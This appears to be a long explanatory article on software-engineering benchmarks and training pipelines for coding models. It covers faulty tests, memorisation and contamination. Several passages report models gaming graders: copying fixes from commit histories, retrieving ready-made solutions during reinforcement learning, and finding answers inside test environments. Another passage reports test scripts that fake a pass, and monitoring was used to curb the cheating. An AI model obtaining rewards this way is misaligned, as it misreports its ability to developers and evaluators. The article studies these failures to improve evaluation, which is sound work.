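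The average repository had 438,000 lines of code, and the average reference solution changed 33 of them. Models in 2023 could not explore the repository on their own, so a search program chose which files to give them. The best model, Claude 2, solved 2% of the tasks. By August 2024, the best agents, which could open files and run code, solved 20%.

A typical SWE-bench task has about 50 tests that check whether existing functions still work, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. Whether a patch counts as a fix therefore often depends on a single test, which the project's developers wrote with their own solution in mind.

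The researchers also used the pipeline to make training data. They gathered 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 other Python projects and trained a model, SWE-Llama, to reproduce the developers' changes. This was supervised fine-tuning, so the pull requests did not need tests. Later projects, including SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, made tasks with tests, so those tasks can also be used for reinforcement learning.

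### Tests that require more than the issue describes

The tests for a fix may call a function that the developer named while writing the fix, and a model that sees only the issue can't know that name. To avoid this problem, Jimenez and colleagues dropped tasks whose first test run produced either of two Python errors for names that don't exist.

That filter misses other unstated requirements. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a setting named "copy" has no effect. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires the code to display a warning with exact wording. They chose the wording in the pull request discussion, which the model can't see. On the old code, this test simply fails, as a fair test would, because no warning appears.

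To find such tasks, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 software developers, who reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the issue left unspecified and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings on each question and removed any task rated 2 or 3 on either. This flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1% as having unfair tests. These and other serious faults eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to make the 500-task set SWE-bench Verified.

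GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the improvement did not come only from choosing easier tasks. The reviewers estimated that an experienced developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks, and more than an hour for only 45.

The review was strict, and a rough calculation suggests that it removed some tasks GPT-4o could pass. GPT-4o had solved 16% of the original tasks. If every removed task had been impossible, all of those solutions would have come from the remaining 32% of tasks, and it should have solved about half of them. It actually solved a third, which implies that it could also pass about 8% of the removed tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that the review had probably removed some good tasks, and accepted this in exchange for more confidence in the rest.

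Some technical faults remained. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, though its *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that leaving out the other 16 would change one model's score by 0.1 points.

### The audit of February 2026

SWE-bench Verified became the standard coding test in announcements of new models. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, and published the results in February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

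OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too strict and rejected working solutions that differed from the developers' own. For example, one task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue is a request to add type information from the code to the diagrams pylint draws. The developers' solution added a function named get_annotation, and the hidden tests import that function by name. If a model gives its function another name, or solves the problem without a new function, the test file fails to load.

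Two earlier checks should have caught this fault. The tests must hit the same import error when they run on the old code, so the filter that Jimenez and colleagues described should have removed the task. The task would also have been removed in 2024 if any of the three reviewers had given it a severe rating, so all three must have considered its tests acceptable.

In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for functionality the prompt did not describe. For example, a pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues in one function. The hidden tests cover all three, but the prompt describes only one. SWE-bench's pipeline was meant to combine the text of all linked issues, so this looks like an error in assembling the task. OpenAI's models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

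In whole numbers, 82 of the 138 tasks were faulty. Dividing by all 500 tasks gives

82 / 500 = 16.4%

A model that solved every sound task but none of these 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time, 80.9%. Most of the gap between the record and 100% therefore consisted of tasks that a model could pass only by guessing or remembering something the prompt left out.

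The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks the auditors examined, not to the whole benchmark. They examined tasks that a strong model often failed, which concentrates faulty tasks in the same way as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam. The other 362 tasks probably contain few tests as strict as pylint's, because o3 passed them reliably. But they could easily contain tests that accept incomplete solutions, which a search based on a model's failures would miss.

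### What the models remembered

SWE-bench's reference solutions are part of widely used public software, and AI developers train models on such code. Removing copies of SWE-bench from the training data doesn't remove the solutions, which also appear in later versions of Django and in its release notes. A canary string can't help either, because it marks only the benchmark's files, not the original projects.

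In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing models' results on pull requests from before that year with their results on later ones. Most models did about equally well on both. But Claude 2 solved fewer than 5% of the tasks from either period, even when given the files that needed changing, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that solve most of the tasks.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers had judged almost impossible. These tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the model's SWE-bench Verified score. One of them requires a new Django parameter named edit_only, which is not specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with that name in about version 4.1, and a guess that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

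To look for memorisation more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, prompt, reference solution and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details from the other model. It could change its approach after each answer. Another model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had revealed the details itself. OpenAI's researchers then read the strongest examples.

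All three models recalled details of some tasks. In the clearest published example, Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier. It closely reproduced the description of a bug in Django's username check and gave the exact replacement code with the right line numbers. GPT-5.2 received part of an issue's title and wrote the same two lines that the Django developers had added, but put them a few lines too early in the function.

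Claude Opus 4.5 identified the right file and function in the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted the code and comment that Astropy's developers had deleted to solve the problem. This is weaker evidence, because it shows that Opus 4.5 remembered the old code, which any model attempting the task can read. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so the experiment shows that memorisation occurs in models from all three AI developers but not how much it raises their scores.

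Remembering a solution is especially useful when a task has unstated requirements. A model that remembers the pylint solution will name its function get_annotation and pass, while an equally capable model that works from the issue alone will probably choose another name and fail. Suppose two models each solve 376 of the 418 tasks that have no known faults, and one also remembers enough to pass 27 of the 82 faulty tasks while the other passes none. The first would score 80.6% and the second 75.2%, and readers could mistake the gap for a difference in programming skill.

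Some knowledge of these repositories is legitimate, since a programmer who knows Django well is more useful than one who doesn't. But a model working on a company's private code can't rely on having seen the fix in training. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, so it stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

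### SWE-Bench Pro: licences and purchased code

Scale AI had released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three groups:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Scale AI keeps the tasks private, to test for overfitting |
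| Commercial | 276 | 18 bought from start-ups | Scale AI publishes only the scores |

The open-source projects use copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes software based on the code to release that software's source code under the same terms. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) argues that this legal risk makes AI developers likely to leave such code out of their training data, but the licences don't physically prevent anyone from collecting it. Only the commercial code was not publicly available. The tasks in the held-out set are private, but they come from public projects, so a model could recall their solutions too.

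The tasks are also larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 require changing only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues excluded small edits, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files. The public set includes Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python, and no repository supplies more than about a hundred tasks.

Scale AI added information to underspecified issues, whereas OpenAI had removed such tasks. Human writers turned the record of each change into a problem statement and a list of requirements based on the hidden tests. Where necessary, they also listed the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. In one task, the model must add Google Books as a source of information for Open Library, an online catalogue. The requirements specify the name of the new function, the web address it should use, and ten details to record about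 each book.

GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them, and Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues say that the tests reject many valid solutions when a model doesn't have the extra information. That is probably the main reason for the drop, but the requirements also specify much of what to build, so part of the drop may come from losing that guidance. With the requirements included, the benchmark measures how well a model follows a detailed specification more than how well it handles the vague requests that developers often receive.

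Under the same limits on time and cost, GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort scored 23.3% on the public set and 14.9% on the commercial code, while Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. The scores could be lower on the commercial code because the models had memorised the public projects, or because the start-ups' code is harder to work with.

OpenAI's contamination test in early 2026 found fewer and weaker signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a whole reference solution. Still, SWE-Bench Pro's protection against memorisation seems to have been partial. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI added a note about evidence of memorisation to its score for GPT-5.5 that April. Anthropic reported that its own checks had flagged some of the problems for Claude Opus 4.7.

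Models could sometimes look up the solution instead of remembering it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the answers from the projects' commit histories, the records of all changes to the code. If a developer trained a model on tasks with the same loophole, the model would get full reward for copying answers.

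### The audit of July 2026

By then, many evaluators had adopted SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, for example, explains that the center switched its public dashboard to the new benchmark from SWE-bench Verified. The best reported score on SWE-Bench Pro's public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Better models explain only part of the 57-point rise. The original model, GPT-5, scored 23.3% with medium reasoning effort, at most 50 turns and a budget of $2 per task. Deng and colleagues also report that it scored 41.8% with high reasoning effort and looser limits, a gain equal to nearly a third of the rise.

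In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit of the public set, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the prompts, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

In the first review, coding agents opened each repository, ran the tests and investigated why models had failed. With access to the code, they could tell whether a model could infer a requirement from nearby files or could only guess it. After several rounds, a researcher read the agents' summaries and decided whether each task was broken. In the other review, five experienced engineers studied each task and formed an opinion before they saw the automated analysis. The agent review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249.

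| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automated filter flagged likely faults |
| Tasks found faulty | 82 | 200 (agents), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% (agents), 34.1% (engineers) |

The two audits looked for faults in different ways, so the last row doesn't prove that SWE-Bench Pro is twice as faulty. The second audit also searched for tests with low coverage, which check too little and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers gave low coverage as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The other faults were overly strict tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts. The Decoder describes one misleading prompt, from an Open Library task, that called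 for one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the prompt would fail.

The low-coverage tasks help to explain how a model could score 80.3% when about 30% of the tasks were broken, because they raise scores while the other faults usually lower them. Without the low-coverage tasks, the engineers' count of broken tasks falls from 34.1% to 24.7% and the agents' from 27.4% to 23.3%. A model that solved all the tasks except these remaining broken ones would score about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'. To reach 80.3%, it would have to pass at least 37 tasks whose prompts or tests the engineers considered unfair, or at least 26 by the agents' count. It may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code, remembered them or copied them from the project's history. The reviewers may also have judged some fair tasks too harshly.

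OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and attributed many of the benchmark's faults to the source of its tasks. Developers write issues and pull requests to collaborate, often over a long discussion, and they write tests to confirm one particular change. The tests don't have to accept other valid solutions, and the original issue doesn't have to include everything the developers later agreed on. Anyone who turns these records into benchmark tasks has to supply the missing information. Scale AI's writers tried to do this for every task, but the audit suggests that they often failed.

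OpenAI called for experienced software developers to write new benchmarks specifically to test models. DeepSWE was already such a benchmark, and Artificial Analysis had replaced SWE-Bench Pro with it in June. Artificial Analysis' current index includes FrontierCode, another newly written benchmark, but no version of SWE-bench, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

### An auditor that also competes

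OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. Its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI published its audit a few weeks later, on 8 July, in the same week it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

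This is a reason to check the audit, but it doesn't make the findings wrong. Anyone can compare the pylint issue with its tests and see that the issue doesn't give the function name. The February audit also found memorisation by OpenAI's own model, and Artificial Analysis rejected SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did. Deng and colleagues had warned that their tests might reject some correct solutions.

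Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly. In October 2026, its leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, still described the public set as contamination-resistant and did not mention the audit. The highest score listed was 61.5%, using Scale AI's own set-up.

Ganhotra notes that OpenAI didn't publish either audit's verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't verify its totals. OpenAI had released its reviewers' ratings with SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Publishing the verdicts from the later audits would let others challenge particular decisions and recalculate every model's score on the tasks that passed. Ganhotra argues that any leaderboard should provide a record of such verdicts and a separate score for the cleaner tasks.

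He would apply the same rule to the private benchmarks that companies now report alongside public ones. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, for example, reports 73.1% on an internal test named Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for the previous model. It doesn't describe the tasks or how OpenAI checked them, and it includes no results for other companies' models.

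## SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench: the coding pipeline run for training

Reinforcement learning needs many more tasks than SWE-bench's 2,294, preferably from other repositories. SWE-bench's training data also lacked working graders. Three later projects produced training tasks with working graders. SWE-Gym repeated the manual method on other repositories, SWE-smith put new bugs into working code, and SWE-rebench had a language model install the software.

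### SWE-Gym: the same method on other repositories

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, ran SWE-bench's extraction script on 358 popular Python repositories and got 64,689 candidate tasks. They then picked 11 repositories that had many candidates and were not in SWE-bench, and set up the software for each version partly by hand. This took about 200 hours and left 2,438 tasks whose reference solutions passed more tests than the old code. Almost a third of these tasks came from pandas, a data-analysis library.

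GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and supervised fine-tuning then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to imitate 491 of the attempts that passed the tests. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

Training the model on its own successful rollouts worked less well. When the researchers added 868 of these to the original 491 and trained again, the score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. In another experiment, they found that easy tasks dominate such collections because a model solves them repeatedly, and that keeping at most two rollouts per task worked slightly better than keeping them all.

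### SWE-smith: breaking code that works

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) installs the current version of a repository once, then creates hundreds of bugs in it. This reverses the order of work in SWE-bench, which starts from an old bug fix and reconstructs the software environment around it.

An agent gets up to 100 steps to install the software and run its tests. A person spends about seven minutes checking the instructions and another minute on a program that reads the test results. The pipeline then makes bugs in several ways:

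- a language model inserts a mistake into a function, or rewrites the function from its description and gets something wrong;
- a program makes a mechanical change, such as deleting a condition;
- a language model undoes an old pull request in the current code;
- a program combines several bugs from related files.

A change becomes a task if it causes at least one of the repository's previously passing tests to fail, and about half of the candidate changes qualified. In the date library from the first section, for example, a program could delete the repaired handling of 29 February, and the leap-year test would fail. A language model then writes a bug report from the change, a failing test and the test output. The original code serves as the reference solution.

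SWE-smith produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human labour. SWE-Gym took ten times as many hours to produce a twentieth as many tasks. Because SWE-smith's tests were written for code that already existed, they seldom require a function name that someone invented later, as some SWE-bench tests do. The tasks would make a poor benchmark, however, because the correct code is public and current.

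SWE-smith trained the same Qwen model on 5,016 successful rollouts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 33 points to 40.2%. Some of SWE-smith's lead over SWE-Gym came from using more rollouts. With only 500, from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model scored 28.2%. That is still about eight points above SWE-Gym's result, but the two projects also used different agent software.

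### SWE-rebench: installation without people

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) used real bugs again and automated the installation of each project. The team started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python repositories, and basic filters left 153,400. For each version of a project, a language model read files such as the installation guide, wrote at most three sets of installation instructions, and revised them in response to error messages. The method worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. After running the tests with and without the reference solutions, the team had 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

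SWE-rebench used a model to check its tasks instead of having people review each one. The model was trained on the human ratings from SWE-bench Verified to predict whether an issue was unclear or its tests were flawed. On ratings held out from training, it identified 42% of the flawed tests and 20% of the unclear issues. It was 79% accurate on clarity, but human reviewers had rated about 80% of those issues clear, so labeling every issue clear would have been about as accurate.

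For *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) filtered the collection much more strictly before using it. They removed tasks whose tests failed on missing names, tasks with very large changes, and tasks with the worst automatic ratings. They also ran the tests 50 times and dropped any task whose results varied, which left 7,249 tasks.

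Researchers first trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate its own successful rollouts, then used reinforcement learning with ten rollouts per task. Halfway through, they dropped the tasks the model had never solved and those it had solved at least two-thirds of the time. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11% to 39%, without a stronger model to imitate.

### The larger collections of 2026

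Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, extended the method to 20 programming languages. The table shows how few pull requests become tasks.

| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 |
| From a suitable repository | 583,809 |
| Software runs, and the fix makes a failing test pass | 41,349 |
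| Three language models consider the issue clear | 33,049 |
| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 |

Running the software eliminates the largest share of candidates, leaving only 7%. To improve on the first version, the team used an agent that tries commands and responds to the results. On 103 tasks with known working set-ups, the agent succeeded on up to 27% of first attempts, compared with 12% for a fixed sequence of steps. With ten attempts, the agent succeeded on up to 63% of tasks, but the team allowed only one attempt per repository to save computing time.

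Badertdinov and colleagues also released more than 120,000 tasks from pull requests with no linked issue. A language model wrote the prompts from the developer's description and code, so they may give away the answer. Of 509 prompts checked, 23% revealed some detail of the solution and 2.4% revealed it outright.

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenSWE, a set of 45,320 tasks from about 12,800 Python repositories. The team used agents to write the installation files and test scripts, and to add tests where the developers' own didn't cover the issue. Building the tasks cost $891,000. The team spent another $576,000 on having the model GLM-4.7 attempt them and on selecting attempts for training. They kept successful attempts only from tasks that GLM-4.7 solved once or twice in four tries. The final training set has about 13,000 attempts from 9,000 tasks, about a fifth of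 the tasks in OpenSWE.

Commercial developers build such collections too. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a later model in the same series, describes more than 10,000 environments in nine languages. *SWE-Universe* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports 807,693 environments. The team used this method for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

Other papers have tried to make inserted bugs more realistic. In *BugPilot* (2025), an agent tries to add a feature, and the pipeline keeps the result if the agent accidentally breaks an existing test. These bugs were harder for models to fix than SWE-smith's. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains models to write bugs like those developers make, using reversed real fixes as training data.

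As the collections grew, builders also had to check the graders automatically. A test script normally signals success with an exit code of zero, but a script that never runs the tests can also return zero. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that simple checks accept such environments. In OpenSWE, an agent reads the test logs and looks for scripts that fake a pass. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using language models to check whether the prompt justifies everything the tests require, to guard against false negatives. The models also check whether the tests enforce what the prompt requests, to guard against false positives.

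### Keeping training and test apart

SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and the 4,578-task training set of *R2E-Gym* (2025), another early collection, all exclude the 12 SWE-bench repositories. Fu and colleagues removed individual tasks that already appeared in SWE-bench Verified or SWE-rebench, a weaker rule because it permits training on other bugs from Django or SymPy.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the difference matters. They took a version of SymPy from just before 2022, inserted bugs, and trained a small model on 700 successful rollouts. They then tested it on 22 SymPy tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from 2022 or later. It solved 21.2%, compared with 13.6% for a model trained on 700 rollouts from a hundred repositories. The training bugs were artificial, so the model could not have copied the fixes for the test tasks from them. It had probably become familiar with SymPy's code.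 The gap is fewer than two tasks, but a larger model showed a similar gap.

Excluding a repository by name doesn't exclude forks of it, or copies of its code inside other projects. The Beam report describes a search for patches that match those in held-out tests, which could catch some of these forks and copies. Such checks are often crude, according to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an online overview of the field. Neither excluding repositories nor searching for matching patches changes the starting model's earlier training data, which may include Django's code.

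The SWE-rebench leaderboard also uses dates, comparing each issue's date with the model's release date and marking results that may be contaminated. Its first test set contained 294 tasks from issues opened in 2025. The test tasks are also in the public dataset, so they can't stay a fair test for long, and the pipeline keeps collecting new ones to replace them.

Most models did worse on the new tasks. DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 version scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified but 21.3% on tasks from March and April. Contamination is only one possible reason, because human reviewers had removed faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified but not from the new set. Comparing two versions of DeepSeek-V3 gives better evidence. The March version beat the December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the two scored about the same on the new tasks. That could mean the later training favoured SWE-bench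 in particular, though one pair of models can't establish it.

### What a higher score on SWE-bench Verified means

Golubev and colleagues tested their model on new tasks at each stage of training. They had kept the May and June tasks out of the training set.

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks, May | New tasks, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After imitation | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
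| After the first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second stage | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The score rose by 28 points on SWE-bench Verified, 21 on the May tasks and 17 on the June tasks, so most of the improvement carried over to bugs the model could not have seen. The second stage helped on SWE-bench Verified but had little effect on the May and June tasks. The published percentages imply only about 40 tasks in each monthly set, which is too few to tell whether that difference is real.

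Part of the improvement comes from learning to operate the tools, which has little to do with finding bugs. The starting model's main problem was badly formatted commands, and the imitation stage, meant to fix this, nearly doubled its score. Pan and colleagues' model had a similar weakness, getting stuck repeating an action on 29% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks before training and 24% afterwards. A model needs to learn to operate the tools only once, so the early gains overstate what more tasks of the same kind would add.

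The new tasks also have the same format as SWE-bench. If the training tasks contain tests that require unstated details, a model might learn to guess what maintainers usually do, and so score higher on SWE-bench Verified's faulty tasks. If OpenAI published which tasks it judged faulty, researchers could check whether a model's gains are concentrated in them.

Results on other kinds of benchmark are scarcer. Fu and colleagues report that training on OpenSWE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 61% to 91% on HumanEval, which asks for short functions, and from 58% to 66% on a set of competition mathematics problems. But they compared it with a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so almost any good fine-tuning might have helped. The HumanEval results support this doubt, because the 72-billion-parameter model reached only 76%, although it beat the smaller model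 on SWE-bench Verified.

*DockSmith* (2026) reports a smaller but more informative gain from training a model to build environments as well as repair code. Adding the building tasks raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line work, by up to 3.4 points. This suggests that some of the skill carries over to other terminal work, though that work is still fairly close to the training tasks.

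### Task quality against quantity

A training set can contain many impossible tasks without much harm. If the tests for 2,000 of 20,000 tasks reject every solution, the model learns nothing from those tasks and wastes a tenth of its attempts. In a benchmark, the same share of faults would limit every model's score to 90%. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), which describes a model that learns by creating and fixing its own bugs, similarly concludes that tasks of the wrong difficulty reduce efficiency but do no harm.

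Dropping tasks that a model never solves also removes many of the faulty ones. Badertdinov and colleagues had a language model label the tasks in their second collection as clean or faulty, then compared a sample of each. GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the clean sample within three attempts and 6% of the faulty sample. The researchers did not test whether removing the faulty tasks improves reinforcement learning.

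In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team used an agent to examine each task's repository, prompt and tests, and to judge whether the prompt was clear and the tests matched it. The team then trained a model with and without this filter. Training on the filtered tasks gave better results on SWE-Bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. Results on SWE-bench Verified were about the same, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the benefit. At least for this model, the gain in quality outweighed the loss of tasks.

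Yang and colleagues' experiments with small models also suggest that variety helps. A model trained on rollouts from 100 repositories did better than one trained on the same number of rollouts from four. The type of bug mattered more than the difficulty of the tasks, which made no consistent difference. With equal numbers of rollouts, models trained on undone pull requests, rewritten functions or mechanical changes each scored about 9% on SWE-bench Verified, while a model trained on deliberately inserted mistakes, the largest group in SWE-smith, scored 5.7%.

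Fu and colleagues compared OpenSWE with SWE-rebench as training data, selecting rollouts from both in the same way. The table gives SWE-bench Verified scores with one of the two agent programs they used.

| Training tasks | 32-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2% | 63.4% |
| OpenSWE | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| Both | 61.4% | 68.0% |

Both models did better when trained on OpenSWE, but it has more tasks, more repositories and different checks, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference helped. Adding SWE-rebench's tasks raised the larger model's score by two points and lowered the smaller one's by one.

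False positives, where a model is rewarded without solving the task, are more dangerous than impossible tasks, especially when many environments share a loophole. For example, a repository's history may include the later fix, which the model can copy. To prevent this, KAT-Coder's developers delete the history, and the Qwen team removes later commits and usually blocks internet access. *SWE-RM* (2025) notes that most coding tasks for training come from automated pipelines whose tests nobody has checked.

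Despite these precautions, 4% of rollouts in the Qwen team's training runs retrieved a ready-made solution. Of those, 72% passed the tests, compared with 60% of all rollouts, so reinforcement learning would have encouraged the model to retrieve solutions. The team began monitoring the model's actions in addition to filtering tasks. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of solutions obtained by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the rate of legitimate solutions rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

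## DeepSWE and FrontierCode: coding tasks written from scratch

SWE-smith needed about a second and a half of human work per training task. For the benchmarks DeepSWE and FrontierCode, programmers instead wrote each task by hand. Datacurve, a start-up that sells training data, released DeepSWE in May 2026. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, released FrontierCode in June.

Someone who writes a coding task from scratch, instead of reusing an old pull request, can ask for something nobody has built and write tests that match the request rather than a particular solution. This takes many hours of skilled work.

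### DeepSWE: short requests, long solutions

DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 active open-source repositories, in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go. Most repositories supply only one task, so a model gains little from knowing one project well. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026) explains that Datacurve gets its tasks from a platform where programmers write challenges and compete. Many of these programmers maintain the projects they write tasks for, so they know what a realistic request looks like.

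The prompts are about half as long as those of SWE-Bench Pro, but the solutions are more than five times as long. VentureBeat gives these averages:

| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Length of prompt | 4,614 characters | 2,158 characters |
| Lines added by the reference solution | 120 | 668 |
| Files changed | 5 | 7 |

The writers also write the tests by hand. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, a third-party guide to the tasks, reports a median of 38 hidden tests per task, whereas most of the original SWE-bench tasks have only one test that checks whether the bug is fixed.

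The tests check only what the program does, so a model can pass them with any internal functions it likes. Shi's talk illustrates this with a function called runHook, which runs code that the user supplies. One test supplies code that finishes at once and checks that it ran. Another supplies code that takes ten milliseconds and checks that runHook waits for it.

A model that handles only the first case fails. VentureBeat reports that this mistake, implementing only one of two parallel features, accounted for about two-thirds of the requirements that Claude models missed.

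DeepSWE has few tasks about locating bugs or reorganising existing code, and none in C++ or Java. Shi also acknowledges that some prompts still hint at a method.

### Datacurve's comparison of graders

Datacurve compared DeepSWE's graders with those of SWE-Bench Pro. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task, for a total of 900 rollouts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. According to its judgments, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The rates for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

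VentureBeat also reports that about a third of SWE-Bench Pro's verdicts were wrong. The two rates add up to about that much, which makes sense only if both are shares of all rollouts. If so, the judge marked about 15 percentage points more of the rollouts correct than the tests did.

Because a model made these judgements, they measure how often the model and the tests disagree, not how often the tests are wrong. If the model misses a subtle bug, a correct rejection by the tests is counted as a false negative. The model's verdicts matched those of DeepSWE's tests in about 99% of rollouts, so it probably made few such mistakes there, but it may have been less reliable on SWE-Bench Pro's tasks.

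The sample is also effectively smaller than 900 rollouts, since one bad test can cause 30 errors. In the worst case, where each task's tests are either always or never at fault, the margin of error on the 24% is about 15 points. Even then, the two benchmarks clearly differ. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro also supports Datacurve's criticism. In some SWE-Bench Pro rollouts, agents passed by finding the answer inside the test environment.

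Kim (2026) ran all 113 of DeepSWE's reference solutions through their tests in *Auditing DeepSWE*, and four failed. All 113 had failed in Kim's first run because Kim's machine was missing a piece of software, so Kim reproduced the four remaining failures separately before publishing them. The four failures could have come from broken tasks, tests whose results vary between runs, or changes in the software the tasks depend on. In June, Datacurve released *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), which removed some unreliable tests, fixed software versions that had changed, and moved grading to a separate, clean environment. Most models scored within a few points of their earlier results.

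### FrontierCode: would a maintainer accept the change?

Maintainers may reject a patch that passes every test, for example because it duplicates existing code or changes unrelated files. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark meant to measure whether maintainers would accept a model's patch. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for 36 repositories they maintain. The prompts are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's and come with the project's rules on testing, formatting and style.

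The grader runs hidden tests of the program's behaviour, along with the project's own build and formatting checks. If the model has written new tests, the grader runs them on the old code, where they should fail. It also limits which files the patch may change and by how much, and uses a language model to assess qualities such as readability.

A language model can also adjust the hidden tests to match the names in a patch, so a correct solution doesn't fail just because it names a function differently. This addresses the fault in SWE-bench's pylint task, but it adds the risk that the model will loosen the tests too much and hide a real bug.

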